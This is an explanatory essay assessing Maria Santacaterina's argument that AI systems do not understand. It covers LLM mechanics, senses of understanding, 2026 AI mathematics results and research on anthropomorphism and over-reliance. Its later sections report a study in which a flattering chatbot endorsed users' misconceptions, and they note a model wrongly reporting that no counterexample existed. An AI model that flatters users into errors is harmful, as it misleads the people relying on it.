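# Maria Santacaterina's argument that AI systems do not understand or think

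## Who Maria Santacaterina is and what the dispute is about

Maria Santacaterina is a board adviser and the author of *Adaptive Resilience*, a management book that Wiley published in 2023. She argues that artificial intelligence (AI) processes data without understanding it and should not replace human judgement. Judgement here means weighing the facts, values and context of a particular case and answering for the decision. Much of the current debate about machine understanding concerns large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether an LLM understands what it writes, partly because they use the word "understand" in several senses.

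### Training and career

Santacaterina's background is in the humanities and business. *Maria Santacaterina*, an undated profile from Speakers Associates, a bureau that books her talks, lists an M.A. in international relations and earlier study of modern languages, philosophy and political sociology. None of her published profiles mentions a computer science degree or experience building AI systems.

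The fullest account of her business career is in the notes to Lasse Rindom's podcast, The Only Constant. They describe more than 25 years as a chief executive, senior executive and chief commercial officer for luxury brands and retailers, across more than 100 markets. Her listed "affiliations" include La Perla, Liberty and Osborne & Little, alongside HSBC, Deloitte and Condé Nast, but the notes give no posts or dates. Speakers Associates says instead that she has spent twenty-five years advising senior leaders on digital transformation. The two accounts may describe different parts of one career, but both are promotional and neither gives a chronology.

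She now runs Santacaterina, a UK advisory firm that she founded. She is also a Fellow in ethics and risk at ForHumanity, a non-profit organisation that drafts audit criteria for AI systems, and ForHumanity's *Maria Santacaterina* confirms the fellowship. The bureau presents it as proof that she bases her view of governance on audit standards rather than opinion. The fellowship is reasonable evidence that she has worked on how organisations should control AI, but it has little bearing on whether an LLM understands a sentence, since no audit standard settles that. Her argument on that question has to be judged on its reasons, as a computer scientist's would be.

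### What she has put on record

The best evidence of Santacaterina's view is the preface to her book, because it is in her own words. She signed it in London on 6 February 2023, and the bookseller Schweitzer Online reproduces it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about ten weeks earlier, but the preface does not mention ChatGPT or language models. She writes about algorithms and machine learning in financial services, government, business and manufacturing. Applying the preface to chatbots extends it, perhaps fairly, to a technology she did not discuss there.

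*Adaptive Resilience* (Santacaterina, 2023) followed in October 2023. Written for company directors and executives, it has 384 pages, more than 80 of them notes. Its nine chapters run from "Vision" and "Strategy" through "Governance" to "Evolution", and no chapter title mentions AI. Santacaterina uses "adaptive resilience" to mean the capacity of people and enterprises to evolve through change while using technology responsibly. The publisher sells the book as a strategy guide, so it is unlikely to be a treatise on the philosophy of mind.

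Three podcast interviews came next. The recordings are public, and each show also published a short written summary, which is weaker evidence because it is in the show's words rather than hers. Her conversation with Rindom was the seventh episode of his series. The Only Constant (2024) released the eighth on 18 January 2024, so hers came out before that. The notes for her episode mention privacy, ethics, the risks and opportunities of AI, and the need to adapt technology to human needs, but include no claim about whether machines understand anything.

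Santacaterina's interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, Tim Scarfe's podcast about AI research, bears most directly on the dispute. Metacast's *Can Machines Replace Us?* (2024) dates the interview to 6 May 2024 and lists it as just over two and a half hours long. According to the show's summary, she argues that AI processes data but cannot understand, or generate new meaning, as humans do. This is the plainest statement of her position in any of the three summaries, but the wording is the show's. Her own words are in the recording and in a transcript available through Metacast's app. The summary's writer chose what to emphasize when condensing the interview into seven paragraphs, and could easily have sharpened a guarded claim or dropped her reason for it.

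The episode's chapter titles are even weaker evidence. In the chapter titled "The AGI Delusion", the two speakers spend about thirteen minutes on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual tasks, although definitions vary. The title doesn't show who chose the word "delusion". The summary is a little more helpful, since it describes Santacaterina as sceptical of claims that anyone will achieve AGI.

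Her third interview was on another podcast, Love & Philosophy, with the philosopher and cognitive scientist Andrea Hiott. *Explore every episode of Love & Philosophy*, a catalogue of the podcast, dates it to 25 August 2024. The summary of the episode, *Remembering Human Resilience in the age of A.I. with Maria Santacaterina*, stresses that technology should complement human capabilities, not replace them. The summary also misspells her surname, which suggests that nobody edited it closely.

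Of the preface and the three summaries, only the summary from Machine Learning Street Talk contains an explicit denial that AI systems understand. The preface supports this denial in substance, because Santacaterina contrasts human consciousness and imagination with what computers do, but it does not use the same words.

This record ends in August 2024. The Speakers Associates profile is probably more recent, since the bureau is taking bookings for 2027, but it covers judgement, accountability and oversight in companies and contains no claim about machine understanding. Her views from 2025 and 2026 are undocumented here, and newer models may have changed her mind or confirmed her view.

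### How a large language model produces text

Suppose someone has just taken a cast-iron pan out of a hot oven and asks a chatbot whether to pick it up by the handle. Software first splits the question into tokens, the words or parts of words that an LLM processes and generates. The LLM's neural network converts each token into a long list of numbers, then revises those lists layer by layer, so that the numbers for "handle" reflect "cast-iron", "oven" and the rest of the question.

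At the end of this calculation the network gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. If the reply so far were "The handle is" and the vocabulary had only three tokens, "hot", "heavy" and "cold", with scores of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 would be about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. At a temperature of 2, they would be closer together, at about 63, 23 and 14 per cent.

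The software then chooses one token. It can take the most likely one or draw at random according to the probabilities, and the random draw is why the same question can produce different answers. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the network computes new probabilities for the next one. This repeats until the software chooses a special token that marks the end of the reply.

The scores depend on the network's weights, often billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training. In the first stage, they run the network over an enormous amount of text and compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave that token. In the example, the penalty is 0.17 if the next word was "hot" and about 3.2 if it was "cold". After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the weights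 slightly to lower the penalty.

A network trained only through this stage continues text in the style of its training material. It might follow a question about a pan with three more questions about pans, as a web forum would. Developers therefore train it further. They may have people compare pairs of answers, or have a program check whether a sum is right or code passes its tests. Training then increases the probability of the kinds of reply that earned a reward. In September 2024, a few weeks after Santacaterina's last interview on record, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained in this way to write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

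Critics of LLMs often say that they "just predict the next token". This is close to correct as a description of how LLMs produce text, although after the later training the probabilities no longer reflect only what an average writer would have put next. But it doesn't explain how the network arrives at a high score for "hot". The network might rely on little more than how often "handle", "oven" and "hot" occur together, or it might carry out a calculation in which something represents the temperature of the pan, and the loop that produces the text would be the same either way.

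### Three senses of "understanding"

Behavioural understanding means using language and solving problems correctly across varied and new cases. A chatbot that tells the cook to use an oven glove has not yet shown this, because a kitchen helper who has learnt by rote never to touch a pan handle would do equally well on that question. The helper would be wrong about a pan that has stood in the sink overnight, or a detachable handle that has been in a drawer the whole time. To credit the chatbot with behavioural understanding, a tester would have to vary the pans, the handles and the waiting times, and include situations unlikely to occur in the training text.

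A system has functional understanding when it has internal states that represent the subject matter and uses them to produce its answer. In the case of the pan, a researcher could look for a pattern of activity in the network that is present when the question is about a hot object and absent when it is about a cool one. The network might not use that pattern, so the researcher would also have to alter it, keep the question the same, and see whether the advice changes. If the chatbot now recommends bare hands, that is good evidence that the pattern contributed to the original answer.

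Lived understanding means grasping meaning through conscious experience, a body and a life in which things matter. A cook knows what a hot handle is because she has burnt her fingers on one. Her hand pulls back to protect her own skin before she has put anything into words. An LLM has no skin to protect, but whether it has any experience at all is a separate question, for which there is no agreed test.

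A person or a machine can have some of these three without the others. A toddler who once touched the pan has some lived understanding of it but can't answer questions about it. An adult born without the ability to feel pain may give faultless advice about burns and can picture the damage, but doesn't know how a burn feels, as the cook does.

Two people could talk past each other here. A software tester asks the chatbot five hundred kitchen questions, finds nearly all the answers correct and reports that it understands heat. A critic replies that it has never felt heat. They don't contradict each other, because the tester means behavioural understanding and the critic means lived understanding, and they could agree about every fact.

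Defining the terms does not end the dispute. Some philosophers hold that words get their meaning from experience, so a system without lived understanding can only skilfully imitate the other kinds. Others hold that understanding consists entirely of having the right internal organisation, whether in a brain or a computer. People also disagree about facts, such as how well LLMs handle problems unlike those in their training data and what their internal states represent. Each sense of understanding requires different evidence. Test questions can support a claim about behaviour, and experiments on the network can support a claim about function, but it is hard to name a measurement that would settle whether the chatbot has a life in which the burn matters.

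Santacaterina's position seems to concern both lived understanding and function. The Machine Learning Street Talk summary mentions consciousness, empathy and intuition among the things AI lacks, which suggests lived understanding. The phrase about processing data sounds more like a claim about mechanism, and hence about function.

### Anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human traits, such as beliefs, feelings or intentions, to something nonhuman. A cook who says a chatbot "was worried about my hand" is anthropomorphising if she means it literally. If she only means that the reply contained a warning, she is using a figure of speech, as people do when they say a car refuses to start. Speakers slip from one use to the other without noticing, and fluent first-person replies make this easier.

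"Anthropomorphism" is often used as an accusation, but the term does not prove that anyone has made a mistake. Whether it is an error to credit an LLM with understanding depends on what the speaker means by "understanding" and on what the system can do. Someone who says that a chatbot understands the danger of a hot pan may mean that it reliably gives sound advice about pans, which a tester can check. They may instead mean that it dreads being burnt, which sound advice could not show. The word "anthropomorphism" does not appear in Santacaterina's preface or in the summaries of her three interviews, but her insistence on the difference between human beings and machines makes her an opponent of the habit.

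## Her argument that AI processes data without understanding it

Santacaterina gives most of her reasons in the preface of 2023, while the conclusion comes from the Machine Learning Street Talk summary on Metacast. Together they make an argument of five steps:

1. From the preface: an algorithm applies formal rules to data that a computer can process, and so chooses between options.
2. From the preface: natural language, morality and a changing reality are too rich for such rules and data to capture.
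3. From both: human thought draws on more than rules. In the preface she names consciousness, imagination and mental abilities that developed over millennia, and the summary adds empathy and intuition.
4. From the preface: computers imitate some of the brain's structures but fail to reproduce the complexity of human thought.
5. From the summary: AI processes data, but it does not understand, and it cannot generate new meaning or ideas as humans do.

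The order of the steps is a reconstruction, and so is any inference from the earlier steps to step 5, because the preface and the interview are fifteen months apart.

The inference from step 4 to step 5 is weak. An aeroplane's wing imitates only part of a bird's wing, without feathers or flapping, yet the aeroplane flies. Partial imitation would rule out understanding only if it left out the part that understanding depends on. In the preface, Santacaterina fairly warns against assuming that a partial grasp of the brain's structure explains the whole, but this warning also counts against her argument. If nobody knows which features of the brain produce understanding, we can't justifiably say that computers lack them.

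Step 3 matters more. If understanding requires consciousness and computers have none, then computers don't understand, which is at least part of step 5, and she hardly needs the other steps. But both premises are large claims, and in the preface she asserts the difference between human consciousness and machines without arguing for it.

### Binary choices and graded probabilities

In the preface, Santacaterina describes algorithms as a narrow set of mathematical rules for making "binary choices" between an intended outcome and a less desirable one. Some software does work like this. Suppose a bank's program approves a loan if the applicant earns at least £30,000 and has missed no payment in the past year. The program refuses a woman who earns £32,000 but missed one payment while she was in hospital. Steps 1 and 2 fit this case well, because the form has no box for her hospital stay, so the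 fact that matters most never enters the calculation.

Now suppose the bank gives her file to an LLM as ordinary text and asks for a recommendation. The reply begins "The bank should", and the network computes probabilities for the next word. The table shows invented probabilities for three candidate words and omits the rest of the vocabulary.

| Next word | File without the hospital stay | File with the hospital stay |
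|---|---|---|
| approve | 25% | 48% |
| refuse | 60% | 17% |
| investigate | 15% | 35% |

The probabilities change because training adjusted the weights on a lot of text in which illness explains a missed payment, not because anyone wrote a rule about hospitals. The software does settle on one word, but a human loan officer also has to settle on one answer, to approve or refuse.

"Binary choices" is therefore a poor description of an LLM. It was incomplete even for the financial software of 2023, since many credit-scoring models estimate a probability of default and let the bank set the cutoff. In the same paragraph of the preface, Santacaterina complains of "black box" outcomes that nobody can explain, but the £30,000 rule is easy to explain. Opaque systems have thousands or billions of adjustable weights, and their calculations usually involve degrees rather than yes-or-no choices. She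 seems to have had both kinds of software in mind but to have described only the simpler one.

Her argument survives the correction, but with a gap. Step 1 holds in a broader form, because an LLM still does nothing except arithmetic and somebody had to type the hospital stay into the file. Step 2 is weaker. She thought nuance escapes an algorithm because its rules are narrow, but that reason does not apply to a calculation that responds to the whole file. To close the gap, she would have to hold that no calculation, however fine-grained, amounts to understanding. The philosopher John Searle defended a claim of that kind, and it needs its own argument. Pointing out that computation is binary is not enough, because a nerve cell also either fires or does not fire at a given moment, and nobody concludes from this that brains understand nothing.

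### "Not yet" and "cannot"

Some of the limits Santacaterina describes in her preface are specific to the time she was writing. She says algorithms are "not yet general enough" for the nuances of natural language and a complex, changing reality, and that computers are only just beginning to learn. Progress since then has largely refuted her claim about generality. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its general-purpose models, which it had not trained specifically for mathematics, had settled a famous problem in geometry. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes the method as a straightforward query to a chatbot. Her remark about a changing reality holds up better, because an LLM's weights date from its training, and it learns of later events only if someone or some tool supplies them.

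The 2024 summary says, with no time limit, that machines cannot fully replicate human intelligence and consciousness. The preface also says that AI cannot compute or fully discern the many dimensions of reality, so Santacaterina was already claiming both a temporary limit and a permanent one in 2023. These claims need different evidence, and her argument is easier to judge if they are considered separately.

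Better performance cannot refute the claim that AI lacks consciousness, and poor performance cannot support it, because a system might pass every test and have no experience at all. A critic who treats the mistakes of a 2023 chatbot as evidence for the claim must also count the proofs of 2026 as evidence against it. Santacaterina can avoid this by resting her case on consciousness alone, but then she cannot use machines' mistakes to support it. The word "fully" makes her claim even harder to refute, because a machine could outdo people at most intellectual work without fully replicating human intelligence.

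### New ideas in mathematics

Her claim that AI does not generate new ideas is easier to test. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give 8 such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős showed that a carefully rescaled grid gives slightly more as n grows, about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and for eighty years most experts agreed.

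OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, its construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* describes this as about one per cent more pairs each time the number of points doubles, a tiny gain that Erdős had thought impossible.

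Nine mathematicians who checked the proof explained the idea behind it in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom, Gowers and colleagues, 2026). The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi in which a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model's construction improves on the grid by taking a piece of fixed size from a richer number system at each step. Sawin shows that an obvious alternative, taking larger and larger pieces of one richer number system, only leads back to Erdős's result. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had looked for a counterexample himself. He had thought of using number systems of increasing degree but found them too intimidating to pursue.

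The nine differ on how original this was. Arul Shankar credits current models with "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom sees a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own construction and finds no powerful new geometric tools in it. Timothy Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample and not a proof, since he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he does not say this happened. Shankar's reading of the model's written reasoning suggests a more orderly search, in which the model runs quickly through a vast range of ideas until it reaches the crucial one and then proceeds methodically. However, the outside experts saw only an edited version of that reasoning, so it is limited evidence of how the search went.

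In Scientific American, two people expressed further reservations. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new", and Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, pointed to very similar ideas in earlier papers that the model had not credited. These reservations affect how much credit the model deserves, but they don't show that AI has no new ideas, because mathematicians also make discoveries by using known tools where nobody expected them to work. Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading mathematics journal, if a person had written it. If writing that paper would have counted as a person having a new idea, then the model's output also contains a new idea.

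Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take each point in space to a point by formulas built from addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space locally, and the conjecture was that another polynomial map can then always reverse it. Alpöge's counterexample is a map in three dimensions whose determinant is −2 everywhere. It sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can send each of them back to where it started.

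Anyone who knows some algebra can quickly check the counterexample, but finding it was harder, as Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog, What's new. For a map of this size to have a constant Jacobian determinant, 1,329 coefficients must all be zero, far more than the number of coefficients that can be freely chosen. Tao thinks it very unlikely that a brute-force search found the counterexample.

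A person was more closely involved this time. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each logical step, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge, in his announcement, credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Alpöge had not yet published his prompts or the model's output when Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* appeared that month. The geometry result is the clearer test of machine originality because the model worked without human help once it had the problem.

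Gowers's distinction between counterexamples and proofs was reassuring only briefly, because in November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes it as one of the biggest open problems in mathematics. This result is far greater, but it is harder to use as evidence of originality. The proof is written in code for the proof assistant Lean and would fill some 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Lean can confirm that every step follows, but it cannot show which steps contain a new idea, and no human has read the whole proof.

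### A reply open to Santacaterina

Santacaterina's recorded statements about machine understanding all predate these results, so this is a reconstruction of how she might answer. Drawing on the summary's phrase "new, intrinsic meaning", she could say that a new result does not yet have meaning for the machine that produced it. The unit distance problem mattered to Erdős, who returned to it for decades and offered $500 for a solution. OpenAI gave it to the model as one item in a collection of his problems. People had to see why the answer was important, and OpenAI itself says that people still choose which problems matter and interpret the results.

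What happened after the Jacobian result gives this reply some support. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that Claude, when asked about the conjecture a few days after the discovery, answered that no one had found a counterexample. A mathematician who had just overturned a conjecture from 1939 would remember it the next morning. Still, this may only show that a model keeps no memory of its work unless someone stores it. A person with severe amnesia could also forget a proof, and we would not say that she had failed to understand it while writing it.

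The explanation of the counterexample also came afterwards. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen object that the AI did not explain its answer, and they try to supply part of an explanation. Tao goes further, starting from the fact that multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, any of which can serve as the linear polynomial while the other two make up the quadratic. Three different starting pairs therefore give the same cubic, which is where the three merging points come from. This lets a reader see why the map behaves as it does, although Tao admits that he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason for one step. He also used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm calculations, so the explanation was not purely human work either.

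Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue similarly in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight, and that the AI proofs have not done so. McBurnett (2026) reports in *After the heroes* that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". But both points are about what people understand, and a proof that nobody can follow is no evidence either way about what the machine understood.

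Buzzard also suggested to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that machines might lack the kind of understanding that comes from absorbing an idea thoroughly enough to rebuild the result from it. He added that the questions machines come up with are boring, obviously true or obviously false. Santacaterina could adopt both points, but they describe abilities that AI may acquire. Gowers guesses that it will soon be good at asking interesting questions.

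Her safest reply is that nothing matters to the machine, which is a claim about lived understanding that no theorem could refute. But to make it, she would have to separate "meaning" from "ideas" and stop denying that AI produces new ideas in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Artificial general intelligence and superintelligence

Santacaterina doubts claims that anyone will achieve AGI or bring about a technological singularity, which the Metacast summary describes as machines surpassing human intelligence in all respects. She argues that these forecasts do not account for how complex and dynamic human intelligence and consciousness are.

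The strength of this reason for doubting AGI depends on what AGI means. If it means matching people across the full range of intellectual tasks, a machine could reach it without being conscious, unless some of those tasks require consciousness. Neither the preface nor the summary gives an example of such a task. Original mathematics once seemed a plausible example, but no longer does. If AGI means a machine with every feature of human intelligence, including consciousness, her doubt follows easily from her premises, but it doesn't apply to a system that only matches people's performance on those tasks.

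In the preface, Santacaterina asks whether researchers should keep trying to create "artificial super intelligence" that surpasses human capacities if people would then be unable to stop the systems. This worry may seem inconsistent with the claim that machines can never match human intelligence.

The two positions are compatible. Her worry is conditional, and a person can think a project unlikely to succeed and still object to it because success would be a disaster. More importantly, a machine can surpass people in dangerous ways without replicating them. A trading system that moves money faster than anyone can follow can ruin a bank without being conscious. In the preface, the passage on superintelligence directly follows a remark that people sometimes cannot explain how an algorithm reached its output, so the danger she has in mind comes from opacity and loss of control and doesn't depend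 on the machine having a mind.

A conflict would arise only if she used her doubts about AGI to reassure company directors that machines will never equal people and therefore need little oversight. She does not do this in the preface, and according to the summary, she agreed with Scarfe that AI needs strong governance.

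## Why she thinks treating AI as human endangers decisions

Santacaterina wrote her book for company directors. Whether AI understands anything matters more to them because people let it make decisions. According to the summary on Metacast, she worries about over-reliance on AI in healthcare, the justice system and business. Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong or when the case calls for a person's own assessment.

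Her remarks suggest a chain of events. An AI system does not understand the case in front of it, but people credit it with judgement and let it make the decision. The system then applies patterns from past data to a case that has changed or was never typical, and nobody checks the result. Neither the preface nor any interview summary sets out the whole chain, so the table marks which links Santacaterina states.

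| Link in the chain | Where she states it |
|---|---|
| AI does not understand the case | Metacast's summary |
| People credit AI with human judgement | Nowhere in the preface or the interview summaries |
| People rely on it too much | Metacast's summary |
| It applies old patterns to a changed case | Metacast's summary, which warns of outdated decisions |
| Nobody catches the error | Partly in the preface, which complains of unexplained outputs and unmitigated harm |

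### Whether she blames anthropomorphism

The preface and the summaries do not mention anthropomorphism, so it is an interpretation to say that Santacaterina thinks people rely too much on AI because they treat it as human.

The closest support for this claim is second-hand. Blinkist's *Adaptive Resilience Book Summary*, which a blog has reposted, condenses Santacaterina's book into five "key ideas". Its last part warns that chatbots may give "the illusion of understanding" although they cannot evaluate situations or ascribe moral values. This points towards anthropomorphism, because people under that illusion would be crediting chatbots with a human ability. But the wording is Blinkist's, and the passage does not connect the illusion with anyone handing over a decision.

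Other writers make the connection explicitly. Ball (2026), in *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, argues that the problems with human-sounding chatbots are spreading from personal relationships to professional work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes human-like language as the most fundamental way an LLM contributes to over-reliance. It also lists other influences, including people's confidence in their own answers and how much they think is at stake.

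These other influences matter because people can rely too much on a system without treating it as human. A driver may follow a satnav down a closed road because she is tired or late, or because it was right the last fifty times. Santacaterina's warning about over-reliance could therefore be correct even if nobody confused a chatbot with a human being.

### Healthcare, justice and business

The Metacast summary names the three sectors but gives no case from any of them, so most of the detail here comes from the preface. There, Santacaterina says it is hard to remove biases and errors from training data. She also complains that "black box" outcomes can leave harm to individual citizens unmitigated and the remaining risks undisclosed.

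Bias and opacity can occur separately. Suppose a court uses a program to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and the program counts earlier arrests. If police patrol one district twice as heavily as another, people who behave identically in the two districts will have different arrest records. The estimate will then be biased even if the formula is easy to understand. A black-box program might avoid that bias, but a defendant would not know which part of its estimate to challenge.

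According to the Metacast summary, Santacaterina advises using AI to enhance human abilities, not to replace them. A recommendation in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026), which collects ethical claims about human-like chatbots, applies much the same idea to mental health. The recommendation would allow such chatbots only as supervised support tools, with a way to detect and escalate crises.

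She also thinks it misguided to automate or standardise complex human decisions, because doing so could dehumanise people. This objection applies even when the system makes no mistakes. A patient may feel wronged if a program refuses her a place on a transplant list and no person has considered her case, even if a panel of doctors would have refused her too.

### An illustration from hiring

The following case is invented. Her Machine Learning Street Talk interview has a chapter of about three minutes titled "Hiring", but the summary does not include what she said in it.

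A retailer receives 200 applications for a shop manager's job. It gives a chatbot its records of every manager from the past ten years and asks which applicants resemble those who stayed. One applicant spent three years caring for her father and then ran the night shift at a parcel depot. The chatbot's paragraph about her begins "I've weighed her experience carefully" and ends with a concern about her commitment. The personnel officer, who still has 140 paragraphs to read, treats this like a colleague's opinion and rejects the applicant.

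In the old records, managers with a gap in their employment did tend to leave early, because the company's fixed rota was impossible for anyone with a relative to look after. The company dropped that rota last year. It has also moved most of its sales online, so the shop now mainly packs and hands over parcels, and experience at a parcel depot is excellent preparation for the job. The pattern in the records was real, but its cause is gone, and no one gave the chatbot this information.

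The company is unlikely to discover the mistake because it can see how the people it hired performed, but not how the applicants it rejected would have. If it later adds this year's hires to the data, people with career gaps will be even rarer in it.

Every step in her argument occurs in this case, but the human-sounding paragraph may have contributed little to the mistake. If the chatbot had returned a score of 34 out of 100, a tired officer might have rejected the applicant just as quickly. Consciousness would not have helped either, since a human recruiter from outside the company, working from the same records and knowing nothing of the rota, could easily have made the same mistake. The chatbot lacked a fact about the company, and the officer who knew that fact did not use it. Santacaterina's recommendation that people manage these systems carefully and make the decision themselves fits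 the case better than her diagnosis does.

### Experiments on human-like design and reliance

Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind, explain why human-like design might lead to over-reliance. People know far more about other people than about machines, so they fill gaps in their knowledge of a machine with what they know about people, mostly without noticing. The paper describes experiments from the 1990s in which participants were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, even though they knew they were machines. It also cites research on voice assistants, which found that fluent speech made an assistant seem more competent and made people more likely to entrust it with more tasks. This research supplies the link between human-like appearance and delegation that is missing from Santacaterina's remarks, although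 asking an assistant to set a timer is very different from asking it to choose a manager.

Newer experiments give the idea only partial support. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested it on 3,500 people in ten countries. In their first experiment, 1,100 people chatted for about four minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Some 68 per cent then rated it somewhat or completely human-like, and 75 per cent rated it conscious. But when an open question asked what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness, while about 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22 per cent the speed of the replies. Evidently, many people will rate a chatbot as conscious when a survey gives them that option, without having thought much about whether it has a mind.

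The second experiment involved 2,400 people, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. The researchers independently varied two sets of chatbot features. The first was a human name, a human emoji, an informal tone and uneven response times. The second was instructions to be warm, show empathy and ask friendly follow-up questions. With both sets, the chatbot's human-likeness rating was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale than with neither (95 per cent confidence interval 0.25 to 0.52). Each set alone raised the rating by about 0.2.

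Human-like design affected trust only in some groups of users. The researchers measured trust with survey questions and a game in which participants could win or lose real money by relying on a partner. They warn that features that build trust in one country may reduce it in another. Participants also did not find the human-like version significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

That null result counts against the chain, in which people hand over decisions because they credit the system with judgement. But there may have been little room for an increase, because 90 per cent of participants in the first experiment had already rated the chatbot intelligent. The conversations were also short and on harmless subjects, so the experiment provides little evidence about a personnel officer who has used the same chatbot every working day for a year.

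In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way LLMs are presented affects what people believe about them. They randomly assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to watch no video or one of three short videos, which presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated how much they thought LLMs had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired. Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, while the machine and tool videos did not change these beliefs.

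Nine months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of reliance, in which participants looked up facts using an LLM's answers. The machine video made them less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers, even though it had not changed their beliefs about the LLM's mind. If this holds outside the laboratory, a company could reduce over-reliance by explaining how an LLM produces text, without first persuading its staff that the LLM has no mind.

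A chatbot's flattery may be more dangerous than its human name. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo (2025) gave novices a complex problem to solve with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. Unhelpful over-reliance occurred in 47.4 per cent of interactions with the flattering chatbot and in 3 per cent with the corrective one. Participants rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71 per cent did not notice the difference in flattery. If the personnel officer had told a flattering chatbot that she doubted the applicant's commitment, it would probably have agreed.

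Some human-like behaviors may protect users. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) argues that a chatbot that admits errors and states its uncertainty can keep people from expecting too much of it, while excessive displays of emotion can lead vulnerable users to trust it too far. The evidence supports Santacaterina's concern about over-reliance but does not show that human-likeness is the main cause of it.

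### Better decisions without understanding

The main objection to her view is that a system need not understand a case to decide it better than a person would. A formula that adds up test scores understands nothing in any of the three senses, yet such formulas have a long record of matching or beating experts. The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the comparison famous in 1954 with *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was clearly better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the expert in 6 to 16 per cent.

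Hiring follows the same pattern. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel and colleagues, 2013) compared two ways of combining the same information about applicants. Predictions made by formula had a correlation of 0.44 with later job performance, while predictions based on experts' judgement had a correlation of 0.28. Squaring these correlations shows that the formula accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in performance and the experts' judgement for about 8 per cent. Both shares are small, but the formula still predicted performance better. One likely reason is that a formula gives the same fact the same weight every time, whereas a recruiter may penalise a career gap in one applicant but not in the next.

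Meehl also saw the weakness in formulas that worries Santacaterina. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema every week, but this week he has broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. The abolished rota in the hiring example is the same kind of reason to overrule a formula.

People mistake ordinary cases for exceptions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation made worse hires on average. Santacaterina's advice to treat AI as an aid therefore has a drawback. A manager who can overrule the system can catch the exceptional case, but she can also make worse decisions in many ordinary ones.

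Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on records of past weather, the kind of data that Santacaterina says may lead to outdated decisions. In June 2025 DeepMind announced a partnership with the US National Hurricane Center that gave the centre's forecasters access to the model's predictions. In that year's Atlantic season, the model's own forecasts of storm paths were more accurate on average than the official forecasts the centre made with the model as an aid, though one season is a small sample.

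### Decisions that are harder to score

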